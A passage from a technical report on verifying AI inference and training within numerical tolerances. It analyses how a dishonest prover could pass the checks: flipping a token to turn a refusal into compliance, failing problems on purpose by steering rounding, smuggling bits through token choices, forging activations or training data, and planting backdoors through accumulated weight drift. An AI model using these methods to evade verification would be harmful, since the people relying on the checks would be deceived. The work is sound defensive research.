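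A tolerance on single tokens therefore has to be very wide in BF16. A limit of 0.21 logits would reject more than a quarter of honest 300-token answers. A limit of 1.89 would reject far fewer but catch very little tampering. When Karvonen and colleagues generated text with a different seed, 79% of Qwen3-8B's tokens still matched and 90% trailed by no more than 1.56 logits, so a prover who changed one token at a time would usually pass.

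Pooling the evidence across tokens works much better. In Qwen3-30B-A3B's output, one test needed 300 tokens to detect 4-bit compression and only 100 to detect a wrong seed. Detecting smaller changes, such as compressing the model's working memory to 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

Honest variation between GPUs limits these tests too. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled A100 and H200 runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B, this variation hid the small rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. After 10,000 tokens the test's AUC was 0.77, where 0.5 is chance, and at a false-alarm rate of 1% it did no better than chance. The honest A100 runs were much noisier than the H200 runs at the wrong temperature. One token in 1,000 trailed by more than 4 logits in honest A100 runs checked on an H200, compared with 0.21 logits in the H200 runs at the wrong temperature. With matched hardware, the same test detected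 the change within a few thousand tokens.

The choice of what to measure matters as much as the tolerance. Karvonen and colleagues also tried a check that uses only *cross-entropy*, the average improbability of the prover's tokens, and needs no shared seed. It was near chance at detecting a compressed model whose temperature had been adjusted to match the honest model's average, while Token-DiFR still detected it. A tighter tolerance on cross-entropy wouldn't have helped, because the two averages were the same.

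They then tried the check on five companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B to the public, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Two matched the number format they advertised, and three diverged further from the reference. At least two of those three used an older version of the template that formats each conversation, which probably explains much of the difference. A customer with a tight tolerance would have flagged all three without learning whether anything was wrong.

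### Fingerprints of activations

Activations give a finer signal than tokens because they differ even when the tokens agree. *TOPLOC*, an earlier scheme, records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the model's last hidden layer, and the verifier compares them with its own. It applies a single threshold to all models, and according to Karvonen and colleagues, this makes it miss small deviations such as compression. Another scheme, *LOGIC*, records the 20 highest token probabilities at sampled positions.

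Karvonen and colleagues' fingerprints, the random projections described earlier, need less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy, but noise greatly increases the amount needed for both. To detect the 8-bit change to working memory in Qwen3-30B-A3B with an AUC of 0.999, the prover had to send 0.28 bytes per token when both sides used H200s, and 7.25 bytes, about 26 times as much, when the prover used an A100 and the verifier an H200. TOPLOC's requirement rose from 0.56 to 32 bytes per token.

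A prover can compute an honest fingerprint for any text, so a verifier who cares about the words still needs the token check, which has a much wider tolerance on each token.

### How much freedom is left

The slack in a token check can be measured in bits, as in the earlier case of an attacker who hides stolen weights in the choice of tokens. Rinberg and colleagues found that about 2% of tokens are branching points, where rounding noise leaves the next token open. If each offers two options, it carries one bit, for an average of 0.02 bits per token. Under their full check, an attacker can still send up to 0.5% of what they could send without it. Naming one of 150,000 tokens takes about 17 bits, so this limit is about 0.09 bits per token, close to the 0.1 that Cankaya and colleagues use. Over 1,000 tokens, the prover therefore has between 20 and 100 bits of freedom, enough for about a million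 different texts at the low end and 10^30 at the high end.

These numbers limit how much information a prover can smuggle out, but they don't mean that the check would accept a harmful text. The verifier scores each token given the words before it, so it accepts only text that the model almost wrote. A million variants are harmless if they differ only in choices like "big" or "large", but a single bit is enough to do harm if it decides between starting a refusal and starting to comply. A prover who wants to insert a particular false sentence will usually fail at its first word, because that word is far from the model's top choices.

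The number of branching points also depends on the prompt. Rinberg and colleagues say nobody knows how many a deliberately chosen prompt could produce. A prover who controls only the server cannot choose the prompts, but one who also poses as a customer can look for prompts whose outputs are uncertain.

### One token and the rest of the answer

A prover who changes one token has to deviate only once, because the model generates the later tokens from the altered text. A verifier who replays that text sees one suspicious token followed by hundreds of correctly generated ones. The prover can stop cheating as soon as the answer is going in the desired direction.

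The evidence on how such a turn affects the answer comes from accidental flips. Most of the answers that Yuan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model gave to 500 mathematics problems diverged in BF16, but its total score had a standard deviation of only about one percentage point, or five problems. The total hides changes that cancel out. If the problems vary independently, their separate variances must add up to about 25. A problem that the model solves in some settings but not others contributes at most 0.25, when its chance of success is one half, so at least about 100 of the 500 problems must have been uncertain.

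That is a rough estimate from 12 settings, and long chains of reasoning can diverge at many points, but it suggests that for a fifth of those problems, rounding alone can decide whether the model answers correctly. Random rounding leaves the total almost unchanged because gains and losses cancel. A prover who could choose the outcome each time could make the model fail all of these problems. If 100 of 500 problems are coin tosses, the model would lose about 50 correct answers, or 10 percentage points, and every answer would still be one it could have written under an honest set-up.

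Accidental changes to refusals are much rarer, at about 0.16% in Kadadekar's small models. A prover who wants to change a refusal can at best wait for a suitable prompt, since most prompts won't offer a choice. Both results show only how often an answer is close enough to a turning point for noise to change it, not what a prover can achieve by choosing the token.

### Forged activations

A prover might also forge the activations to hide a substitution. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli et al., 2026) tested this on a check that needs far less computation from the verifier than re-running the model. The prover commits to every activation of a run. The verifier picks a random neuron in the output layer, recomputes its value from the true weights and the committed activations that feed into it, then moves to one of those inputs and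 repeats this until it reaches the start of the network. A model that gives different outputs should also have different activations, so it should fail the check somewhere along the path.

Anchuri and colleagues tested whether one model's activations could pass as another's. They trained one image classifier to tell dogs from cats and another with the same architecture to tell dogs from squirrels, then compared the two on 3,522 pictures of dogs, which both could recognise. They also compared versions of the language model Llama-2-7B. The activations did not pass in any of these comparisons. The researchers then tried three strategies for forging activations to fit an incorrect output, and all three were detected on every one of the millions of paths they examined.

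In one of the three attacks, the prover swapped the most and least likely tokens in the true model's output and tried to make the activations fit. The smallest resulting deviation was 0.031, while typical honest differences in Yao and colleagues' FP32 runs were 0.00001 or less. The two scales may not match, but if they are roughly comparable, a verifier could have set its tolerance anywhere in the three orders of magnitude between them and caught every forgery. Shrinking the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 would not have caught any more of these forgeries.

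Swapping the most and least likely tokens is also about the largest possible change to an output, so this test has the same weakness as TAO's. Forging activations to fit a swap between two nearly tied tokens would need much smaller deviations, and how tight the tolerance must be depends on how small they can get.

Anchuri and colleagues warn that stronger attacks may exist, and they give a limit on detection that holds at any tolerance. If a prover alters a single neuron in a layer of *N*, one random path finds it with a probability of at most 1/*N*. For a layer with 4,096 neurons, the verifier would need about 12,000 independent paths for a 95% chance of finding it. Checking random paths is adequate against a prover who substitutes a whole model, since nearly every path then shows a discrepancy, but it is a poor defence against one who makes a few well-placed changes. Recomputing every activation,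 as TAO's challenger does, removes the limit but requires a full run of the model.

### The experiment that would settle it

None of these tests covers a prover who aims at a nearby token that matters. An experiment on this case could use an open language model in both FP32 and BF16 on at least two types of GPU, with tolerances calibrated to a stated false-alarm rate. The researchers would pick positions in ordinary answers from four groups, where the gap between the top two tokens is below 0.1 logits, from 0.1 to 1, from 1 to 5, or above 5.

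At each position, the simulated prover would try to move the output to the runner-up token and, separately, to a token the researchers had marked beforehand as harmful, such as a wrong digit in a calculation or the first word of an answer the model should refuse to give. The researchers would repeat every attempt at several tolerances, from ten times the calibrated level down to the level of honest noise, and apply the whole protocol each time, including a comparison of the final logits. A shift of 0.77 logits that is possible under per-operator caps might shrink to almost nothing under that comparison.

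After each successful change, the model would generate the rest of its answer without further tampering. Raters who didn't know which answers had been altered would judge whether the meaning, correctness or safety had changed. They would judge accidental flips from honest runs in the same way, so that the experiment could separate the harm the prover adds from the harm noise causes anyway.

Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one attack in 1,000 succeeds would take about 3,000 attempts without a success in each group and at each tolerance. Yao and colleagues had 250 for each fifth of their targets. Four groups, two targets, two number formats and five tolerances make 80 combinations, so the full test would take 240,000 attempts, each needing many passes through the model. That is a lot of computation for an academic group, though not for a company that serves models.

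The result would be a curve of harmful changes against tolerance for each number format. If the curve reaches zero well above the noise between honest runs, a verifier can set its tolerance at that point and gains nothing by going lower. If it falls steadily but is still above zero at the noise level, each reduction in noise adds a measurable amount of protection, and a customer can decide how much to pay for. If it hardly falls at all, the verifier needs an exact match for any answer where one wrong token would do serious harm.

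## How far trained weights can drift within a tolerance

During training, a prover who gets one small deviation accepted can add another at each later step. Over a long run, these deviations can add up to a large change in the final weights.

### Checking one segment at a time

Honest runs on different GPUs drift apart over thousands of steps, so verifiers divide a long training run into segments. The prover saves a checkpoint every *k* steps and logs the training examples used in each step. To check a segment, the verifier loads the checkpoint at its start, repeats the *k* steps on the same examples and compares the resulting weights with the prover's next checkpoint. The segment passes if the distance between the two sets of weights, usually the 2-norm of their difference, is at most the tolerance *t*.

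Each check starts from the prover's own checkpoint, so numerical noise from honest training has little time to build up and the tolerance *t* can stay small. But the verifier never adds up the deviations it accepts. If the prover shifts the weights by almost *t* in the first segment, the second check starts from the shifted weights and measures only the deviation added in the second segment.

Suppose the deviation in each segment is a vector of length *t*, and later training passes it on unchanged. After *N* segments, the weights differ from those of an honest run by the sum of these vectors. If the prover aims every deviation in the same direction, the sum has length *Nt*. If the deviations are random and independent, they partly cancel and the sum typically has length √*N* × *t*. Over 10,000 segments, aligned deviations can therefore produce a drift of 10,000*t*, while random ones typically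 produce about 100*t*.

Real training magnifies some deviations and shrinks others. Let λ be the factor by which one segment changes the size of a deviation already in the weights. The chosen drift is then at most *t*(λ^*N* − 1)/(λ − 1), and the typical random drift is *t* times the square root of (λ^(2*N*) − 1)/(λ² − 1). For 10,000 segments, this gives:

| Change per segment (λ) | Largest chosen drift | Typical random drift | Ratio |
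|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 1,000*t* | 22*t* | 45 |
| 1 | 10,000*t* | 100*t* | 100 |
| 1.0001 | 17,000*t* | 180*t* | 96 |
| 1.001 | 22 million *t* | 490,000*t* | 45 |

A tiny change in λ affects the drift more than any change the verifier is likely to make to *t*. A single model can have directions of every kind. Training tends to undo a deviation that makes the model worse on its training data, but not one that matters only for inputs the data never contains, such as a backdoor's trigger.

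In every row, the drift is proportional to *t*, so halving the tolerance halves the drift. The drift is zero only when *t* is zero, as in Verde and the recorded-rounding scheme of Srivastava and colleagues.

A verifier who can't reduce *t* to zero could still add up the differences across checks, as with repeated checks on outputs. Each check produces a difference vector, and the running total takes no more space than one copy of the model. A prover could avoid detection by varying the direction of its deviations, but they would then add up to a smaller change in the weights too. Honest differences between two types of GPU may also be biased in one direction, so the verifier would first have to measure that bias on trusted runs.

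Changing the length of the segments may not help much. If honest noise grows as √*k*, where *k* is the segment length, the tolerance must grow at the same rate, while the number of segments falls as 1/*k*. The total drift allowed is then proportional to 1/√*k*, so making segments four times as long halves it. If the noise grows in proportion to *k*, the total stays the same.

### The rise and fall of proof-of-learning

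In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed this kind of check to let a company prove that it had trained a model, since a thief who stole the final weights would not have the log. The check would also let a model's owner verify work done on other people's computers. They argued that producing a false log should take at least as much computation as training the model.

Their protocol leaves the verifier to calibrate the tolerance, and they suggest the average size of a few training steps as one rule of thumb. That is very loose, because with a checkpoint every 100 steps, the weights may be off by about the length of one step at each checkpoint. With a checkpoint at every step, the verifier would accept an error as large as the step itself. To save work, the verifier recomputes only the few largest changes in each epoch (one pass through the training data).

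*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reported that in most of its settings, false proofs had smaller errors than honest ones and took less work to produce. If that held in general, tightening the tolerance would be useless, because any tolerance that accepted honest proofs would also accept the false ones.

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that the false proofs depended on a generous setting, with a checkpoint every 100 steps and a tolerance of 0.1. The tolerance is a fraction of the distance between two independently trained models, so ten 100-step segments at full tolerance could cover that whole distance. A run of 78,000 steps has 780 segments. When Fang and colleagues cut both the checkpoint interval and the tolerance by a factor of ten, they could no longer get the false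 proofs to work.

That change multiplied the number of segments by ten and divided the tolerance by ten, so the product *Nt* stayed the same. It stopped the false proofs because it made each segment harder to fake. *Nt* is therefore an upper limit on drift, and the drift a prover achieves may be much smaller.

Fang and colleagues found false proofs that pass at any fixed tolerance, whatever the interval. Producing them took less computation per update than running one batch of data through the model. In their tests the tolerance was 0.008, and the errors stayed far below it throughout the run. A fixed tolerance has this weakness because training steps vary greatly in size. When a claimed change in the weights is smaller than the tolerance, the comparison gives almost no evidence of how the prover obtained it.

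They therefore tried scaling the tolerance to the size of the weight change. Let *g* be the prover's change in the weights over a segment and *g*′ the verifier's. The segment passes only if the length of *g* − *g*′ is less than α times the length of the shorter of *g* and *g*′. With α = 1, this rule stopped every false proof known at the time.

When α is 1, *g* − *g*′ must be the shortest side of the triangle it forms with *g* and *g*′, so the angle between the changes *g* and *g*′ is below 60 degrees. For smaller values of α, the angle is at most 2 arcsin(α/2), or about 6 degrees when α is 0.1. At α = 1, a prover could stay just within the rule and still steer the weights far from where honest training would take them. Rounding noise is far smaller than a normal training step, so most verifiers could use a much lower α.

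Fang and colleagues prove that for any required rate of accepting honest steps, each step has a smallest tolerance that achieves it. They don't claim that their own rule is the best one, and nobody knows how to calculate the smallest tolerance because it depends on the weights, the hardware and the software. The proof assumes that honest results spread out smoothly. Where honest machines produce identical bits, the best tolerance is zero.

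In a test where the verifier checked only the five largest changes per epoch and the prover knew this, the verifier never checked the invalid ones. Choosing segments at random after the prover has committed to the whole log would keep the prover from controlling which ones are checked.

### False claims about training data

A tolerance on weights also limits how much a prover can lie about its training data. In *data forging*, the prover keeps the real checkpoints but swaps some of the logged training examples for others that would have changed the weights in nearly the same way. The prover can then deny having used copyrighted or personal data. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured whether the errors from existing forgeries could pass as rounding noise.

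They first measured the noise by training four models with between 1,601 and 5.7 million weights, repeating each step ten times and keeping the largest distance between the original and repeated weights. In FP32, this distance never exceeded about 10^-6 on the same type of GPU and was unrelated to model size. In BF16, it reached 6 × 10^-4.

Forging a whole batch produced errors at least 10,000 times the largest honest error in FP32 and about 100 times in BF16. A verifier using FP32 could therefore set the tolerance at 100 times the largest honest error and reject all of these forgeries, so a tighter tolerance wouldn't catch any more of them.

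Forging a single example is much easier to hide because a batch averages the effects of all its examples, so in a batch of 100 the forged one accounts for a hundredth of the update. In FP32, the errors from these forgeries ranged from about ten times the honest noise to nearly 100,000 times. In BF16, with batches of 100, some were as small as the noise itself. Each reduction in the tolerance, down to the noise level, exposes more forgeries, but in BF16 some would escape even then.

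The easiest examples to forge were those the model already predicted well, because they barely change the weights and replacing one with another makes little difference. Early in training, the model predicts almost nothing well. Each example appears in every epoch, so a prover who wants to erase one from the log has to forge every appearance, including the early ones. A verifier who can check only some training steps should probably include some early ones.

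The tolerance only works this well if the verifier knows the right noise level. Suliman and colleagues describe a verifier who owns an RTX 4090 and measures noise of 10^-8 when repeating the training of a small image classifier. An honest prover's result from a Tesla V100 could differ by as much as 10^-6 and would fail. Settings that force deterministic arithmetic cut the error to zero between runs on the same type of GPU, but raised it from 10^-7 to 10^-6 between the two types. A verifier without the prover's hardware may do better without those settings.

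Some forgeries would pass any tolerance. Suliman and colleagues prove that two different batches can give exactly the same update in a fully connected network if the batch is large and the first layer is narrow. With a batch of 32 images of 784 pixels each, that layer can have at most 30 units. The forged batches they built had errors of about 10^-7, similar to the noise in honest training. However, their method allows any number as a pixel value, while an image file can store only whole numbers from 0 to 255. A verifier who rejects invalid pixel values would therefore catch these forgeries, even though a tighter tolerance on the weights would not. Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding a forgery made of valid images is computationally infeasible.

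### Rounding noise and different seeds

All these tolerances apply only when both parties start from the same weights and train on the same examples in the same order. Two honest trainers who choose their own random seeds will end up with very different weights, so a tolerance that accepted both would have to be much wider.

Fang and colleagues trained models repeatedly with the same architecture, data and optimiser, changing only the starting weights and the sampling of the data. Copies of one image classifier, ResNet-20, were 71.5 apart on average, although each copy's weight vector had a length of 55.5. Two unrelated vectors of that length would be about 78 apart. A file of zeros is 55.5 from each copy, which is closer than the copies are to each other on average. A tolerance wide enough to accept the typical difference between copies would therefore also accept the zeros.

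| Comparison | Distance between the weights |
|---|---|
| One step, same GPU type, deterministic settings (Suliman and colleagues) | 0 |
| One step, same GPU type, FP32 (Suliman and colleagues) | Up to about 10^-6 |
| One step, different GPU types, FP32 (Suliman and colleagues) | 10^-7 to 10^-6 |
| One step, BF16 (Suliman and colleagues) | Up to 6 × 10^-4 |
| Whole run, different seeds (Fang and colleagues) | 58 to 71.5 |

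The rows come from different models and the last one covers a whole run, so the exact ratios mean little. But the gap between drift from rounding and drift from different seeds is around five orders of magnitude even in BF16, and seven or more in FP32. Adjusting a tolerance can't close that gap, so a verifier who wants to use one has to hold the randomness fixed first.

The order of the data also needs to be fixed because a trainer can plant a backdoor just by reordering the examples, as shown in earlier work that *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) cites. A prover free to choose the order could therefore tamper with the model even if every step replayed bit for bit. The prover and the verifier can prevent this by generating the order jointly, with the kind of coin flip that Cankaya and colleagues use for network packets.

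The prover has similar freedom in choosing the starting weights. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues use a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the values in each layer with the random distribution that the prover claims to have used. The test would catch a stolen model presented as a random initialization, but not a prover who made thousands of random draws and kept the one they preferred. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, in a class of feedforward networks, backdoored weights can be statistically close to honestly trained ones even for someone who sees every weight.

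### Comparing several trainers

A customer who can't control every source of randomness can ask several providers to do the same piece of training and look for an outlier. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues built a method called RTTD on this idea. The customer sends the job to one main provider in short sub-runs and collects the model after each one. At random, the customer also sends some sub-runs to other providers and measures the distance between every pair of returned models. Models from honest providers should form a cluster. If the main provider's model falls outside it, the customer treats that provider as malicious.

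RTTD allows for randomness in honest training in two ways. The sub-runs are short and start from the same weights, which limits how far honestly trained models can drift apart. The customer also bases the acceptable range on the spread of the returned models instead of setting a tolerance in advance. Distance measures designed for comparing models, such as *Zest*, worked much better than those used in earlier backdoor defences.

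In a test where half of the providers were malicious and each planted its own backdoor, RTTD identified 99.6% of them. It remained accurate with as few as three providers, and Jia, Wyllie and colleagues report that it withstood several attacks by provers who knew how it worked. They tested it on image and text models. The range it accepts is far wider than rounding noise, so these results suggest that teaching a model an ordinary backdoor changes the weights by much more than the randomness in honest training does. To catch a prover who uses such methods, the tolerance doesn't need to be close to rounding noise.

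RTTD can miss a prover who spreads the change thinly over the whole run, because each sub-run starts from the main provider's last model. Segment checking has the same weakness, but RTTD's tolerance is wider. RTTD also assumes that malicious providers don't collude. If two of three providers inserted the same backdoor, their models would cluster together and the honest provider would look guilty.

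The customer needs hardly any computing power but pays for the extra training. Repeating one sub-run in ten on two other providers would add 20% to the training. A provider who tampered with only one sub-run would then have a 90% chance of avoiding comparison.

### Checking on the trainer's own machine

Storing checkpoints is a problem for large models. In FP32, one copy of a model with 2 billion weights takes about 8 gigabytes, so 10,000 checkpoints would fill 80 terabytes. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) describes a system that avoids storing them.

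At every update, a checking program on the trainer's machine multiplies the weights by a fixed set of random directions and hashes the results to make a short fingerprint. It records the fingerprint in a signed log with hashes of the data and the optimiser's internal state. The fingerprint at the end of one update has to match the one at the start of the next, so the trainer can't swap the weights between updates without detection. For about 1% of updates, the program also repeats the computation from a temporary copy of the weights and compares the results. Anyone can later check the log with little memory or computation.

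Liu and Sharma avoid nondeterminism by repeating each sampled update with the same compiled program on the same hardware, which allows an exact match and therefore a tolerance of zero. According to their proof, honest trainers always pass if the update gives the same result each time. The result could vary with training kernels that use atomic additions.

The overhead was at most 19% in time and 11% in memory for a model with 2.02 billion weights on two GPUs. That was a favourable case, because the program could do some of its copying while the GPUs were exchanging data. Recorded rounding takes somewhat more time, though it also works when the verifier has a different type of GPU.

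Liu and Sharma then added undeclared data to training runs, left out declared data, or replaced one with the other. They report near-certain detection at the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. However, they spread the changes evenly over the run, which makes them easier to detect. If the program repeats 1% of updates, the chance of missing *m* altered updates is 0.99^*m*, which is about 5% for 300 updates but 99% for one. A trainer who packed the same poisoned data into a few updates would usually escape detection, unless the program repeated a much larger share.

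A different weakness is that the checking program runs on a computer the trainer controls. Liu and Sharma assume the trainer can't forge the program's behaviour or alter its code, which they protect by making it very hard to read. This is probably adequate for a public leaderboard of research models, one of the uses they propose, but two states with a treaty would be unwise to rely on it.

### How small a harmful edit can be

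To judge whether accumulated drift is dangerous, a verifier has to compare it with the smallest harmful change to the weights. For the last layer of a language model, that change can be roughly estimated. The gap between the logits of tokens A and B is (*w*_A − *w*_B) · *h*, where *h* is the final hidden state and *w*_A and *w*_B are the two tokens' rows of weights. The smallest edit that closes the gap moves one row along *h* and the other by an equal amount in the opposite direction. If this edit has total length *L*, it changes the gap by √2 × *L* × ‖*h*‖, where ‖*h*‖ is the length of *h*.

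If *h* has 4,096 entries with a typical size of 1, its length is 64, and overturning a margin *m* takes an edit of length *m*/90. The table gives that length and the number of segments a prover would need to build it up, assuming that each segment covers one step and the tolerance equals the largest honest error that Suliman and colleagues measured.

| Margin to overturn (logits) | Length of edit | Segments needed in FP32 | Segments needed in BF16 |
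|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.000011 | 11 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 1,100 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.011 | 11,000 | 18 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 110,000 | 180 |

In FP32, a prover with 10,000 segments could overturn a margin of about 0.9 logits, which is small but exceeds the margins of many tokens. In BF16, the tolerance hardly protects the last layer, since fewer than 200 segments could overturn a margin of 10. In a model with 5.7 million weights, a random change of the same length as the prover's would typically move the logit gap about 2,400 times less.

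These figures are rough, because they assume that training passes the edit on unchanged and use noise levels from models much smaller than a modern language model. They also cover only edits to the last layer, and a prover who changed all the layers together might need a smaller edit. However, each edit targets one input, and giving a model a reliable backdoor without spoiling its other answers is harder and probably takes a larger change. A verifier can also make tampering harder by setting a separate tolerance for each layer, so that the prover can't use the model's whole tolerance on the last one.

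Liu and Sharma tested deliberate edits on a model with 100 million weights. They used an optimiser to try to change the model's behaviour on one set of texts while preserving its behaviour on another and keeping the fingerprint unchanged. At a relative precision of 10^-5, the fingerprint detected every edited model, and trying to hide the edit made it harder to change the first behaviour without damaging the second. The test measured how well the fingerprint detects edits, not how small a harmful edit can be. Any fingerprint shorter than the list of weights must also miss some changes. Liu and Sharma prove that a missed change must alter many weights, but this doesn't rule out a small change to every weight.

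### Measuring accumulated drift

Two measurements on the same model would settle most of this. The first is the length of the shortest edit that gives a finished model a specified harmful behaviour, such as a backdoor that works nine times out of ten, without changing its scores on ordinary tests. The second is the honest noise per segment, measured in both FP32 and BF16 on at least two types of GPU. Dividing the first by the second gives the number of segments a prover would need if every deviation counted in full.

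The second measurement would show how much of each deviation survives training. A simulated prover would train the model from the beginning and push it towards the same behaviour while staying within the tolerance. Control runs would add random deviations of the same length. With tolerances of 1, 10 and 100 times the honest noise, two number formats and 20 repeats of each combination, the experiment would take 240 training runs, half of them controls, plus 40 honest runs. A university group should be able to do this for a model with 100 million weights.

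The researchers should also keep a running total of the differences in every run. This adds almost no work for the verifier, and it might reveal a steady push in one direction that no tolerance on separate segments could catch.

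## Whether sensitivity bounds turn a tolerance into a guarantee

A mathematical proof could rule out attacks that nobody has tried, which an attack test can't do. If a model can't magnify a small change by much, a small tolerance on its activations or weights allows only a small change in its output. A verifier who knew how much the model can magnify changes could set the tolerance so low that no accepted deviation would alter the answer.

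### From a tolerance to a safe margin

The usual measure of magnification is the *Lipschitz constant*, the smallest number *K* such that any two of a function's outputs are at most *K* times as far apart as their inputs. Tripling a number has constant 3. The exponential function has no finite constant, because it gets steeper without limit.

Suppose a proof shows that tampering can move each logit by at most η. The leading token's logit may fall by η while a rival's rises by η, so tampering can't change which token leads if the lead exceeds 2η. With η at 0.05, this guarantee applies to every token that leads by more than 0.1 logits, which was about 99% of tokens in Cooper and colleagues' tests. A token with a smaller lead may also stay ahead, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

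A verifier who runs the whole model and compares the final logits can apply this rule directly, with the tolerance as η. Sensitivity bounds matter when the verifier does not compare final logits, for example when it checks only the weights, or checks each layer separately using the prover's own input to that layer.

The error in a layer-by-layer check builds up as follows. Let *h*ₗ be the activations after layer *l* in an honest run, *p*ₗ the prover's activations, and *e*ₗ the distance between them. The verifier runs layer *l* on the prover's *p*ₗ₋₁ and accepts *p*ₗ if it lies within *t* of the result. The distance *e*ₗ then has two parts. One is the new deviation, which is at most *t*. The other is the old deviation after the layer has magnified it, which is at most *K* times *e*ₗ₋₁. So

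*e*ₗ ≤ *K* *e*ₗ₋₁ + *t*

With no initial error, the bound after *L* layers is *Lt* when *K* is 1 and *t*(*K*^*L* − 1)/(*K* − 1) otherwise, the same form as the bound for drift over training segments. The table gives the bound for 36 layers, as in Qwen3-4B, taking the final error as the bound on each logit.

| Magnification per layer (*K*) | Error bound at *t* = 10^-5 | Error bound at *t* = 10^-8 | Tolerance needed to protect a margin of 0.1 |
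|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00036 | 0.00000036 | 0.0014 |
| 1.1 | 0.003 | 0.000003 | 0.00017 |
| 1.5 | 44 | 0.044 | 1.1 × 10^-8 |
| 2 | 690,000 | 690 | 7.3 × 10^-13 |

Tightening the tolerance a thousandfold reduces every bound a thousandfold, while lowering *K* from 2 to 1.5 reduces the bound almost 16,000-fold, because the bound depends on the 36th power of *K*. Typical differences between honest FP32 runs reach about 10^-5 per operator, and at that tolerance the bound protects a margin of 0.1 only if *K* is below about 1.2. At *K* = 1.5, protecting the same margin would require a tolerance smaller than the rounding error of a single FP32 operation on a number near 1, so honest provers would fail the check.

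### Why the bounds are loose for transformers

Nearly all large language models are *transformers*, which alternate attention steps with feed-forward steps. Each step adds its result to its input, so the output is *x* + block(*x*). In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) point out that this can double the bound even when the block magnifies nothing, since the output is 2*x* if block(*x*) equals *x*. With two such steps per layer, the bound can grow fourfold per layer, or by a factor of about 5 × 10^21 over 36 layers.

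Attention is worse because its standard form has no finite Lipschitz constant, as Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*. Attention replaces each token's vector with a weighted average over the sequence, and the weights depend on products between the vectors. Suppose three tokens have the single numbers 0, *s* and −*s* as their vectors, and all the attention parameters are 1. The first token weights all three equally, so its output is 0. If its own number rises to 0.001, the weights shift towards *s*, and the output moves by 0.067 when *s* is 10 and by 6.7 when *s* is 100. The magnification keeps growing without limit as *s* increases.

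Real inputs are bounded, because a model has a finite vocabulary and a finite context. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) therefore treats the restriction to bounded inputs as minor, and cites a finite bound for attention on such inputs. But the bound grows with sequence length and the size of the inputs, according to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026). The same model would have a weaker guarantee for a long document than for a short question.

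Kim and colleagues designed an alternative that computes the weights from distances between vectors instead of products. It has a finite constant for all inputs, and their bound grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length when error is measured by its largest entry. But a developer would have to build and train a model around it, so it doesn't help with existing models.

Multiplying the constants of successive layers makes the bound looser still, because the product is correct only if each layer magnifies the same direction as the one before. Suppose odd-numbered layers double the first of two numbers and halve the second, and even-numbered layers do the opposite. Every layer has a constant of 2, so for 36 layers and *t* = 10^-5 the recursion gives 690,000. But each pair of layers cancels out, so the worst error a prover could actually build up is 54*t*, or 0.00054. Using the exact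 constant for the whole network would avoid this problem, but computing it is intractable in general, even for networks without attention.

### Training a model to be insensitive

Newhouse and colleagues tried to build the bound into the model. They limited the size of the weight matrices after every training step and removed normalisation, which would have invalidated the bound. They also replaced *x* + block(*x*) with a weighted average of the two terms, which doesn't magnify changes in *x* if the block doesn't. The table gives next-token prediction results for models with 145 million weights.

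| Model | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary baseline | None | 39.4% |
| Tightest limit on weights | 10 | 21.2% |
| Looser limit | 10^110 | 36.5% |
| Loosest limit | 10^264 | 39.5% |

A bound of 10 would be useful to a verifier, but achieving it reduced accuracy by nearly half. The model that matched the baseline was trained on four times as much text and had a bound of 10^264, which is too large for any number format in use to provide a guarantee.

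That figure probably reflects the method of calculation more than the model. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in the model with the 10^264 bound was 160, against 148,480 in the baseline, so the model was operating far from the worst case. Newhouse and colleagues used a simple method that combines the bounds of the components, and they left tighter methods for later work.

A low Lipschitz constant is also not enough by itself. Dividing all of a model's logits by 10 divides the constant by 10, but it shrinks every margin by the same factor, so the model is no safer. Safety depends on the ratio of the margin to the constant. The approach did improve this ratio on small image classifiers. Two networks with the same accuracy of about 45% had bounds of 15.2 and 7,619, and the one with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy as attackers altered the pictures more.

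### Extending the bound to weights

A proven sensitivity bound on the weights would help most against backdoors, because it would cover every input of limited size, including a trigger that the verifier never tries.

If a layer multiplies its input *x* by a weight matrix and tampering changes that matrix by *E*, the output changes by *E* times *x*, whose length is at most the size of *E* times the length of *x*. Later layers then magnify this change like any other deviation. Newhouse and colleagues note that sensitivity to weights and sensitivity to inputs are closely linked.

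In the earlier estimate for FP32 training, a prover with 10,000 segments could change the weights by a total of 0.01, enough to overturn a margin of about 0.9 logits by editing the last layer. Suppose that the model has 36 layers with one matrix each, that no layer magnifies errors, and that activations have length 64. In the worst case, the change is spread evenly and each layer contributes about 0.11 logits, which gives a total bound of 3.8. The margin rule then protects only tokens that lead by more than 7.7 logits. Cutting the tolerance tenfold would lower that threshold to 0.77. In BF16, where honest noise per step was up to 600 times as large, the total bound would exceed 2,000 logits even under these generous assumptions.

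### Bounds on one operator at a time

Yao and colleagues consider it impractical to carry rounding bounds through a deep network, so TAO computes them only for single operators. Once a dispute has narrowed to one operator whose inputs both sides accept, that operator has no error from earlier operators to magnify.

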